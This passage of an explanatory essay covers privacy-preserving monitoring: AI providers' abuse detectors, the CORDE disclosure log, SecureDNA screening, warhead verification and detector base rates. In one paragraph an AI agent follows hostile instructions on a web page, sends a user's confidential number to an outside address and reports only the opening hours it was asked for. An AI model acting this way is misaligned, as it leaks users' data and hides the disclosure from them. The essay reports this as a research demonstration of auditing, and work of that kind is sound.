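OpenAI decides whether to act against a customer based on the label, and the customer can appeal by sharing some of the flagged material. This works well if the material isn't confidential. But a law firm that is wrongly flagged may have to choose between revealing a client's papers and losing access to the model, so the customers with the strongest claim to privacy may find it hardest to correct a mistake.

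The exception for child abuse images applies to all three arrangements. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If its detector flags an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, so a false alarm exposes the whole image rather than a label. A hospital that submits medical photographs of children would have reason to ask how often false alarms occur.

The system also covers only part of OpenAI's business. The Next Web reports that it excludes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention. Zero retention also does not apply to the features developers use to store files or conversations, because those features are designed to keep data.

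In a short technical assessment based on the white paper, Shiina and colleagues write that the system limits each review to predefined signals of bounded size, but that the total amount of information released over repeated reviews remains an open issue. The label calculation above shows why limiting each review is not enough by itself.

A white paper can show that a design would protect privacy if OpenAI built it as described, but not that OpenAI's servers run that design. In August, before the white paper appeared, Gogia called the architecture entirely feasible and said the difficulty lay in verifying it. Customers with their own storage can check part of the claim, because their logs can record each time OpenAI's software reads something. But they have to trust OpenAI about what happens to the readable text while the detector examines it.

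Attested hardware could reduce that need for trust. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers. It processes their prompts and responses in isolated hardware that outsiders can check. If OpenAI ran the detector in the same hardware and let customers verify it, they would have evidence about both the model and the monitoring. The value of that evidence would still depend on how well customers knew what the approved software does.

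### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

As an alternative to its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic lets customers store their conversations themselves, manage the encryption keys, and choose fully automated review. They can switch on each control separately. A customer that switches on all three keeps its conversations in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own access rules. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

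Automated review is optional, so a customer that stores its own data but leaves it off has apparently not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Two customers using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can therefore have quite different protection.

Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. One bank quoted in the announcement said it would keep custody of its data while "Anthropic operates the detection". The arrangement protects stored conversations from a thief who breaks into Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot give a court data it does not have. But the detector has to read the conversations to find an attack, and holding the keys does not let a customer check what the detector does with the conversations while it reads them. Shiina and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies working on confidential AI, but its announcement does not offer customers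 attestation for the detector.

The announcement also omits the length of the rolling window, which determines how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape notice. It does not specify what Anthropic receives when an alert goes to the customer. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, so it can act if the customer does not. If Anthropic receives nothing, it depends entirely on customers to deal with misuse.

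Control also brings customers more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated company's security team will have to staff the queue of alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and reading the data. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious activity by employees, but at a small company alerts could go unread and so protect nobody.

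In early December 2026 Anthropic was still introducing the system. According to its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, eligible customers receive access in phases, and applying does not guarantee access. The company aims to make the system broadly available this autumn. Until then, the temporary exception to the 30-day rule covers only organisations that Anthropic has notified.

### A record of everything that leaves

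OpenAI and Anthropic both try to limit what the monitoring releases. Shiina and colleagues at the Japanese company Acompany take a different approach with a prototype called CORDE. Anything derived from a user's data stays inside the protected area unless the software first records its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. Users can read this record at any time and use it as evidence to object to a disclosure, but CORDE does not determine which disclosures are acceptable.

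A demonstration of CORDE used an AI agent and invented data. A user told the agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to outside services. Later, the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hostile instructions, and the agent followed them and sent the number to an outside address. Its answer to the user gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the outgoing request was already in the log, where the user could find it.

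The user then wanted the provider to investigate without learning the number. A second AI agent read the saved conversation inside the protected area and wrote a report that identified the web page as the cause and omitted the number. CORDE recorded the report before the provider received it. A similar procedure could help OpenAI's wrongly accused law firm, because an AI investigator could examine a disputed conversation without anyone at the company reading it. However, Shiina and colleagues tested only this invented incident, and an AI investigator can misjudge a case or include a detail it should omit.

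#### The problem of two logs

A provider that controls the log could try to hide a disclosure by deleting its entry. CORDE runs the log in separate protected hardware and numbers each user's entries in order. When a user asks for their records, the log signs the number of the latest entry together with a random number the user has just supplied. If the signed answer gives the latest entry as number eight but the user receives only seven entries, the user knows that one is missing. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an answer signed before the eighth entry existed.

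These checks don't reveal hidden disclosures if the provider runs two logs. The AI service could record its disclosures in one log, while the provider shows users who ask for their records another log that contains none. Both logs run the approved software on genuine hardware, so both pass attestation. Neither log has been altered or is missing any numbers, so the other checks pass too.

CORDE gives each log an identity to prevent this. When a log starts, it generates a pair of keys inside the protected area, and the private key never leaves that area. The public key serves as the log's name. Each running copy of the AI service is tied to one log and reports that log's public key to users, who check it before they send any data. When users later request their records, they accept only answers with signatures that trace back to the same key. The second log cannot produce these signatures because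 it has a different private key.

Another copy of the AI service might bypass the log by reopening a saved conversation while the user is offline and recording its disclosures elsewhere. To prevent this, the log also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to AI software that has the approved measurement and is tied to the same log.

#### What the log costs and what it assumes

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent attempted the same 723 tasks with and without CORDE. The average time per task rose from 153.66 seconds without it to 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Each task involved about 18.5 requests to outside services, and recording each request took 43 milliseconds. The records matched all 13,402 outgoing requests.

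The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If a faster model finished the average task in 15 seconds, the same extra 0.68 seconds would add about 4.5%, which most users would probably still accept. Both versions ran on protected hardware, so the figure excludes any delay from the hardware. The agent completed only 13.28% of the tasks in either version, so the test is weak evidence of how the log would perform with a capable agent that worked differently.

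One shared log could handle about 877 entries per second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. Larger services could use several logs, since each user needs a complete record of only their own data.

Someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would accumulate about 370 of these entries daily, and few people would read them all. The log is more useful to a company that can search it automatically, or to a user who already suspects something.

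CORDE also assumes that the provider wants to keep its users' trust. Shiina and colleagues expect the provider to seek private data if it can do so without leaving evidence, but not if users could find out. For example, a provider could record a message in a code that only it understood, but they assume it would not, because the entry would remain for someone to examine later. That assumption is reasonable for a company that depends on its reputation, but less so for a company under a secret government order or an employee about to leave.

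If too many of the log's computers fail at once, the log loses its private key and users can no longer retrieve their records. A replacement log has a new key, so users' devices report an error, as they would if the provider had tried to cheat. Shiina and colleagues make the provider responsible for keeping the records available, but users have no cryptographic way to tell whether a loss was accidental or deliberate.

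A log that users can read also suits some kinds of monitoring better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already send alerts to the customer, so a record of each alert would reveal little more. The police would be much less willing to use such a system, because a suspect could read the log and learn of the investigation.

### Physical attacks and dependence on chip makers

All these designs fail if someone can get data or keys out of the chip. On 30 September 2025, researchers in Belgium and Britain published Battering RAM, a physical attack that defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. On 28 October, an American group published TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. The results also undermined Nvidia's protected mode. Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine appear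 genuine, so the user's device would accept it and send the data.

Intel and AMD say that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. Such attacks require access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the owner of the data centre, who may be the party the customer wants to keep out.

It therefore matters who has the machines. sol pbc writes the software for its journal service, but Microsoft has the hardware, so a physical attack would need Microsoft's help or a failure of Microsoft's security. Customers lose that protection if an AI company runs its detector in its own data centre, because the same company then controls the software and the hardware. Attestation doesn't solve this, because a signed statement normally identifies a chip without showing where it is or who has physical access to it. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware protects against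 the operator's software, and exclude leaks through timing and other side channels.

Users also depend on a few manufacturers. The journal software accepts a machine because AMD and Nvidia vouch for its parts. If a thief stole a manufacturer's signing keys, or a government forced the manufacturer to sign false evidence, the software could not detect it. Checking both companies' signatures makes a machine harder to fake, but a serious flaw in either company's chip could still expose the text. The minimum firmware version protects only against flaws that the manufacturer has found and fixed.

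### Updates and large programs

A security fix changes the software's measurement, and users' devices will reject the new version until they have the new expected value. jer and extro build the expected values into the open-source program that each user installs, so they cannot change what users' devices accept without publishing a new release, which anyone can inspect. But an urgent fix can reach users only as fast as they install the new release.

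A provider could instead have users' devices accept any software version it signs. Updates would then be immediate, but users would again have to trust the provider. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, uses a public log of approved software versions, and Shiina and colleagues suggest the same for CORDE. Researchers can examine each version in the log, though a harmful one might run for some time before anyone understood it.

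Inspection takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, another service for processing private data with AI. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, and its two technical phases ran from April to September. It covered the system's overall architecture, its encrypted connections and Google's hardened AI chips, among other parts. It excluded the platform built on AMD's protected hardware and the phone apps that use the service. A customer who relied on the review would need other evidence for those excluded parts, and new evidence for any part that Google later changed.

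Automated checks can cover more code with less effort. In CORDE, the sections of the agent program that handle private data contain 184 lines, but they call outside libraries. Shiina and colleagues' checking tool had to follow those calls through 41,622 low-level statements to confirm that the code could not send data out without recording it. This took less than eight minutes, so a provider could repeat it for every update. The tool did not check the program that runs the language model, so users have to trust that program to keep each person's requests separate and to send nothing outside.

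The language model is harder still to inspect. A measurement can confirm that the detector is the same file of numbers that an auditor approved, but nobody can tell which conversations it will flag by reading those billions of numbers. If a provider retrained the detector to flag an extra subject under an existing label, the measurement would show only that the file had changed. An auditor would have to test the new version on examples, and could easily miss a subject that nobody thought to include.

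## DNA orders and arms inspections, where both sides have secrets

Users of a messaging service rarely have a say in what its detector looks for, and many would rather it had none. In some other fields, the monitored party also wants the check to work. Companies that make synthetic DNA do not want to supply anyone planning a pandemic, and a state that has promised to dismantle warheads wants its rivals to believe it has done so. Each side has secrets to protect, but they can agree on what the check should look for.

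### How SecureDNA compares an order with a secret list

Biologists order DNA by sending a supplier its sequence of chemical bases, and the supplier makes the molecule. An order may reveal a drug company's unpublished research. A few orders contain sequences from dangerous viruses or toxins, so suppliers compare orders with a list of hazards. The list is also sensitive, because it could help an attacker evade the check or draw attention to a threat that few people know about.

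SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, lets a supplier check an order against the list without showing the order to the service or receiving the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, including the cryptographers Adi Shamir and Andrew Yao, describe how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024).

The supplier's software first cuts the order into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 letters. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30. The software also works out which proteins the DNA could produce and cuts those into windows of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The list contains windows of the same lengths from known hazards, plus some predicted variants that would probably still be harmful. SecureDNA removes from the list any window that also occurs in harmless organisms.

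Ordinary hashes of these windows would protect neither side, because anyone could hash every published genome and look for the results in the supplier's query or in the list. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key held by separate computers called keyservers. The supplier blinds each window with a random number before sending it to the keyservers, so they can help compute the hash without seeing the window.

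Suppose, again using ordinary numbers, that a window has the value 7 and the secret key is 5. The supplier multiplies 7 by a random number, 3, and sends 21 to a keyserver. The keyserver multiplies 21 by the key and returns 105. The supplier divides by 3 and gets 35, which is the window's value multiplied by the key. The supplier has obtained this result without learning the key, and the keyserver has not received the 7.

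A thief who stole the key could test guesses about both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits it with Shamir's threshold secret sharing. In the arrangement that Baum and colleagues illustrate, any three of five keyservers can do the job together. Suppose that three of them hold the pieces 8, 13 and 20, which are points on the curve $5 + 2x + x^2$. Each multiplies 21 by its own piece, and they return 168, 273 and 420. The supplier combines these answers with the rule that recovers a secret from three points:

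$$3 \times 168 - 3 \times 273 + 420 = 105.$$

This is the answer a single keyserver would have given, but nobody has put the key together. The keyservers regularly replace their pieces of the key, so a thief has to break into three of them between replacements.

The supplier then sends the keyed hashes to a database server, which holds the list in the same form and looks for exact matches. The server returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and identifies the matching hazard if it is publicly known. A company that makes DNA for customers can treat the answer as advice, but the answer is binding for a benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

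The server also sends a signed and dated receipt that records how many windows it checked and against which version of the list. This gives suppliers their own reason to take part, because if someone later misused the DNA, they could use the receipt to show that they had screened the order properly.

Even when nothing matches, screening reveals the order's length to the database server and may reveal that two orders share a window. The supplier has to read the whole order to make the DNA, so the customer's sequence is hidden only from the screening service. Customers with a benchtop machine get more privacy because their sequences never leave the laboratory in readable form.

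### What the tests found

Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. These totaled 67 million base pairs, 6 million of which stored digital data. More than 99% of the sequences passed, and the system would have denied 0.41% of the genes. The team estimated that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

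The test produced no random false alarms. None of the data-storage DNA triggered an alert, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. If random false alarms are independent, finding none in 67 million base pairs means the true rate is probably below one per 22 million base pairs. The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year, so this result is compatible with up to about 450 random false alarms annually.

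A match is not evidence of bad intent, however. The sequences came from ordinary commercial orders, so most or all of the customers probably had legitimate reasons for placing them. More than a third of the denied genes came from a relative of a listed virus rather than the virus itself. Baum and colleagues do not count these as false alarms, because nearly all the relatives can also cause disease.

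The published evidence on missed hazards is less detailed. Baum and colleagues checked that the system detected sequences from controlled organisms, but they give no detection rate for their tests with disguised sequences. They expect screening to become gradually less effective as AI tools design new proteins, because a new design may not match anything on any list.

Better figures exist for the industry as a whole. NIST, the US standards institute, describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* the monthly tests it has run with SecureDNA and two other organisations since August 2025. Each test includes 200 dangerous sequences, 200 harmless ones and 600 that are not scored. As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 96.75%, so a typical supplier missed six or seven of the dangerous sequences. To pass, a supplier must detect more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classify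 more than 75% of all scored sequences correctly. A supplier that caught every dangerous sequence could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and still pass.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found weaknesses outside SecureDNA's core cryptography, which they did not break. SecureDNA's servers could not verify which supplier was contacting them, so in some circumstances an attacker could have got past the query limits that stop people from reconstructing the list by trial and error. Version 1.1.0 of the software adopted the reviewers' solution.

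Sherman and colleagues also point out that the SecureDNA Foundation generates the key, creates the certificates on which all the others depend, and releases the software. Splitting the key protects against someone who breaks into a keyserver, but users still have to trust the foundation.

The SecureDNA team told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered threats and for the choice of variants. In Baum and colleagues' paper, every hazard on the list was already public. Sherman and colleagues disagree with the team about how important secrecy is, and note that a much simpler design would work if the list could be public. The more complex design is easier to justify if scientists use it as Baum and colleagues hope, to add a new threat without revealing it to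 anyone, including the people who run the servers.

### Letting legitimate researchers through

A vaccine laboratory may need DNA from a dangerous virus. SecureDNA lets the laboratory attach an exemption token to its order so that the database ignores matches with particular hazards.

Suppose a team working on a poultry vaccine needs sequences from severe strains of bird flu. A researcher selects those strains and sends a request to the institution's biosafety officer, who signs it with a physical security key. The officer's authority comes from a chain of certificates that runs through a national agency to the SecureDNA Foundation. Members of the laboratory can then order the listed sequences, but only for delivery to its registered address. Each exempted order for a public hazard triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers.

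This works because biosafety officers have often already approved research on such organisms, and the token lets software check that approval. It also shifts some of the risk, because a corrupt or careless officer could approve a bad request, and the notices would go to people at the same institution.

Suppliers without such a system have to investigate customers themselves, with varying results. In 2025 NIST ordered DNA that included fragments of the smallpox virus, for use in diagnostic tests. It placed twelve orders with different suppliers, and suppliers followed up with NIST on nine of them. The other three went through without questions, because the supplier either didn't screen, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

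### The rules on DNA screening

The US government's 2024 framework asked federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it had suppliers check windows of 200 DNA letters, with a change due in October 2026. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, well over a year late.

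*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, summarises the new policy. People with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more with NIST-verified software, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

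SecureDNA can flag matches as short as 30 letters, already below the new minimum, but it would still need NIST's verification before certified suppliers could use it to comply. The reporting rule may be harder to meet, because operators of verified screening software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. From its database server, SecureDNA can tell that some hashes matched and which machine sent them, but the server doesn't have the readable order. SecureDNA could probably report the match, but the supplier would have to provide the sequence and the customer's name.

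The policy therefore changes how information is released, as well as what triggers the release. In SecureDNA's original design, a hit goes to the supplier, which can refuse the order or ask for an exemption. Under the new policy, a hit may also reach the police, and the supplier may hold the customer's trade secrets for eight years.

Many suppliers want stricter rules, partly because companies that screen have to compete with companies that save money by not screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them.

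王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped design SecureDNA, welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could get around the 50-letter minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy does not cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy also has no legal force abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) thinks in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty.

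### Testing a warhead without looking at it

A state that has agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads could cheat by presenting dummies and keeping the real weapons. Inspectors need to tell the two apart, but measurements good enough to identify a warhead could also reveal how to build one.

Engineers first tried to solve this with information barriers, machines that measure the warhead and display only "valid" or "invalid". The machine has to hold the secret measurements while it analyses them, so the host country worries that the inspectors have bugged it. The inspectors also worry that the host has rigged it.

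In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) explains the method and reports an experiment with it.

The test sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors. Each detector is a glass tube of gel that contains tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a detector can already contain some when an inspection starts.

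Suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 500 behind the thickest part of a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detector to enough neutrons to produce 700 bubbles. The inspection adds 500, bringing the total to 1,200. For a detector behind a thinner part, the host might preload 300 bubbles, and the inspection would add 900. Every detector ends up with about 1,200, which the inspector could have predicted before arriving. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a similar test with photographic film, in which a genuine object leaves a flat grey image.

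Random variation could also reveal information about the warhead if the counts varied more behind some parts of it than others. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, for which the variance equals the mean. Adding two independent Poisson counts gives another Poisson count, so in the ideal case the total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$, whatever share of the bubbles came from the preload.

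The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors start with a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one taken from a deployed missile of their choice. The host brings a set of preloaded detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. If the host has prepared some sets for dummies and one for the real warhead, the cheat works only if every set happens to be assigned to the kind of object it was prepared for.

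With $n$ objects, and a chance $\beta$ that a mismatch escapes notice, the host's chance of getting away with it is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7%.

### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium cover and put a row of seven detectors behind them. They tested an object identical to the reference and four fakes, ten times each, and added up the counts for each detector. The statistic $T$ in the table measures how far the seven totals were from uniform, and would average 7 for genuine objects.

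| Object under the cover | $T$ | Chance that a genuine object would differ at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.4 | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | About 3 in $10^{16}$ |
| One aluminium cube in place of steel | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The genuine object passed, and three of the four fakes failed by a very large margin. The fourth was borderline and would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject an object only when a genuine one had less than a 1% chance of differing as much. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

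The experiment did not quite achieve its goal of revealing nothing. The host's measurements of the reference contain random errors, which carry over into the preloads and make the final counts vary slightly more in some places than in others. An inspector who tested many genuine objects might learn something from this variation. The host can make the effect as small as it likes by measuring the reference more times beforehand. The team used only one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment demonstrated the principle but not a usable inspection system.

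### Why a failed test reveals more

The preload hides the warhead's shape only if the right object is in front of the detectors. If $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of bubbles a genuine warhead would add and $N_{\text{item}}$ is the number the inspected object adds, the detector ends with

$$1200 - N_{\text{ref}} + N_{\text{item}}.$$

When the two are equal, they cancel. Suppose the host instead presents an empty container that barely affects the beam. The detector with a preload of 700 then collects another 1,200 bubbles and shows 1,900. The inspector can subtract 1,200 to find the preload and work out that a real warhead would have added 500. Repeating this for every detector produces the image the host wanted to hide. A more realistic dummy would reveal only how it differed from the warhead, unless the inspector could find out what the dummy contained.

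Philippe and colleagues suggest that this could deter cheating, because a host that substitutes a dummy risks giving away its design. But an honest host could also reveal something by putting a genuine warhead in the wrong position or making a mistake with the preloads. A state might refuse the test for that reason even if it didn't intend to cheat. The two sides would need a way to deal with mistakes, such as letting the host rehearse in private.

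The test also applies only to the objects that the host presents, so a treaty would need other kinds of monitoring to find warheads hidden elsewhere. Limited openness of this sort has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections and exposed the insides of their missile silos to each other's satellites, as Drexler recalls in *Security without Dystopia*.

### Checking agreements on AI

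Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have a similar problem. An inspector might want to know whether a data centre was training a larger model than the agreement allowed, while the data centre's owner would want to protect the model, the training data and the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that ways to check large-scale computing while preserving confidentiality could be especially valuable. A state that could confirm its rivals were complying would have less reason to fear that complying put it at a disadvantage.

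According to the report, states could eventually combine many independent checks, partly because they will not all trust the same equipment. For example, an inspector who trusts the counters inside a chip can use them to see how much work the chip has done, while one who doesn't could estimate this from physical signals measured by sensors outside the chip.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that uses signed hashes, a secure environment and a random choice similar to the one in the warhead test. The inspector picks the sample at random, so the data centre's owner cannot predict which records the inspector will check and falsify only those.

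Arms inspectors can compare a warhead with a genuine one from a deployed missile, but AI training has no equivalent reference. Permitted training runs can look quite different from one another, so the software has to classify the work instead. The secure environment is also a weak point, because somebody with physical access to a protected chip may be able to defeat its protections, and the inspected state owns the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states could spend billions of dollars on getting around the checks, which is a much more demanding standard than a commercial service has to meet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the technical checks need more research, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break them before states can trust them.

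### An auditor that answers only agreed questions

Rival AI companies could use a simpler version sooner. Suppose two companies promise not to train models on their customers' private conversations. Each wants evidence that the other is keeping its promise, but neither will open its records to a competitor. A human auditor could check both, but would then know both companies' secrets.

One proposal is to have a language model do this inside protected hardware. The two companies first write and sign a plan that lists the data each will provide, the exact instructions the model will follow and the permitted outputs. Each company uses attestation to check that the hardware is running the agreed program, then sends its data encrypted. The model reads the data, and ordinary code limits the output, perhaps to a single "yes" or "no" each week. At that rate, even a badly misled model could reveal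 at most 52 bits a year.

The plan can also allow appeals. If the model wrongly reports that a company has broken its promise, the company probably has a document that explains the mistake. It can submit the document to the same protected program, which reassesses the case under rules that both sides approved. The rival sees the new result but not the document. This could make false alarms less harmful, although a company that cannot find the right evidence would still face a false accusation.

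A model's judgement is less reliable than an exact match between hashes, and the audited company has an incentive to mislead it. Both companies need to be able to inspect the model in order to trust it, but this also lets each of them study its weaknesses in private. The plan could list several suitable models and have the hardware pick one at random at the last moment.

A company could also send the auditor clean records and do its forbidden training elsewhere. The hardware can prove that it examined the records it received, but not that it received all of them. A person with broad access to the company's systems would have to visit from time to time to check that the auditor was still connected to the right data. A human would therefore see secrets again, although much less often.

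Developers have built an open-source prototype that runs example plans on real protected hardware. In one plan, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's conversations concerns work. The program releases only totals for groups of at least three. The public demonstration is not secure because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data. No opponent with a serious reason to cheat has tested it yet.

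### Why these cases are easier than monitoring the public

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts can negotiate over every detail. In Philippe and colleagues' protocol, the inspectors can take some of the detectors home to test them, and both sides measure the neutron beam with their own equipment. Either side can refuse to continue if it is dissatisfied. A person who objects to a scanner on their phone can only switch to another phone or app, and can't inspect the scanner or negotiate over its list.

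Mistaken denials are also manageable because there are few denials. With fewer than 100 a day worldwide, human experts could examine every denied DNA order, and most of the customers would have a biosafety officer who could vouch for them. If a messaging service with a billion messages a day flagged messages at the rate SecureDNA denied genes, it would have about four million to examine daily, and few of the senders would have anyone who could certify that their messages were innocent.

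It also matters how definite the question is. Both sides can agree on a fairly definite answer to whether two objects are the same, or whether a sequence is on a list, and can test this in advance, but whether a message is grooming depends on context and on who is judging. An AI treaty could fall anywhere between these, depending on whether it limited how many chips a country used or what it used them for.

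Consent has limits even in the easier cases. A supplier may agree to screen its orders, but a customer who wants to build a weapon does not, and can look for a supplier that has not agreed to screen. The bills in Congress aim to close that gap by requiring screening from suppliers that have not volunteered. Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the official list of dangerous sequences, so certified suppliers and their customers will no longer decide the trigger by themselves.

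## How often the alarm is right

Cryptography and protected hardware can ensure that a system releases only what its detector flags, but they don't make the flags correct. If dangerous people are very rare, even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people. The number of innocent people exposed for each dangerous one depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of monitored people who are dangerous.

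### One dangerous person in a million

Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a population of a billion, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 plotters, along with 999,999 innocent people. It would therefore expose about 1,010 innocent people for each plotter it finds.

In general, if the base rate is $p$, the detector catches a fraction $s$ of the dangerous people and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

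$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

In this example, a flagged person has about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter. The effect of a second check is easier to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that a given person is a plotter are 1 to 999,999. A flag multiplies them by $s/f = 0.99/0.001 = 990$, which gives about 1 to 1,010. A second flag, from an equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies them by 990 again and brings them close to even.

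| Checks, per billion people | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 999,999 | 1,010 |
| Two, fully independent | 980 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| Two, but the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 100,000 | 102 |

Adding the second check causes few extra plotters to be missed, but its benefit depends on the two checks making independent errors, which is hard to achieve. Two language models that learned from similar text will probably both misread the same dark joke, and the last row shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when their errors overlap even modestly. If a person does the second check by reading the flagged messages, about a million innocent people lose their privacy to that reader before the false alarms are filtered out. To protect them, software has to do both checks before it releases anything.

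The calculation assumes that the detector judges each person once. If it instead judged every message and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, someone who sent 10,000 harmless messages a year could expect ten false alarms, and almost everyone who sent that many would have at least one.

A single accuracy figure is of little use for something this rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9999% of these people correctly.

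### What companies and police in Europe reported

EU law requires companies that voluntarily scan messages for child abuse to report their error rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects these rates and gives a rare figure for the base rate. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 per million. The true share may be higher, since Microsoft could count only what it detected.

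Three companies gave error rates based on actual errors:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A match with a known image that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | An item that Meta restored, or an account action it reversed |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | A flag for a new image or grooming on which moderators took no action |

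These percentages are not comparable. Google's is the most informative about matching, but it covers only 1,834 flagged items in 2024, ten of them wrong. Meta's leaves out mistakes that users didn't appeal, and users appealed only about 5% of the 1.5 million items Meta acted on that year. Yubo's detectors had the harder task of classifying material that nobody had catalogued. None of the three rates measures how much abuse the software missed.

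Google's figure is also much worse than laboratory tests of hashing would suggest. The Commission repeats the estimate that PhotoDNA produces at most one false match in 50 billion. At Microsoft's base rate, about one flag in 135,000 would then be wrong, but Google's reviewers rejected one in 183. The comparison is rough because Google uses its own tools and its base rate is unknown, but a gap this large suggests that most of the rejected matches were not chance collisions. A correct match can also be a false alarm if the list contains a picture that a reviewer considers legal.

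The report also confuses precision with the false positive rate. It says that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are right, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the pictures are abuse images, which might be the case in a test collection. At Microsoft's base rate, a 0.1% false positive rate would mean about 370 false alarms for every true one. To reach 99% precision at that base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 37 million harmless pictures.

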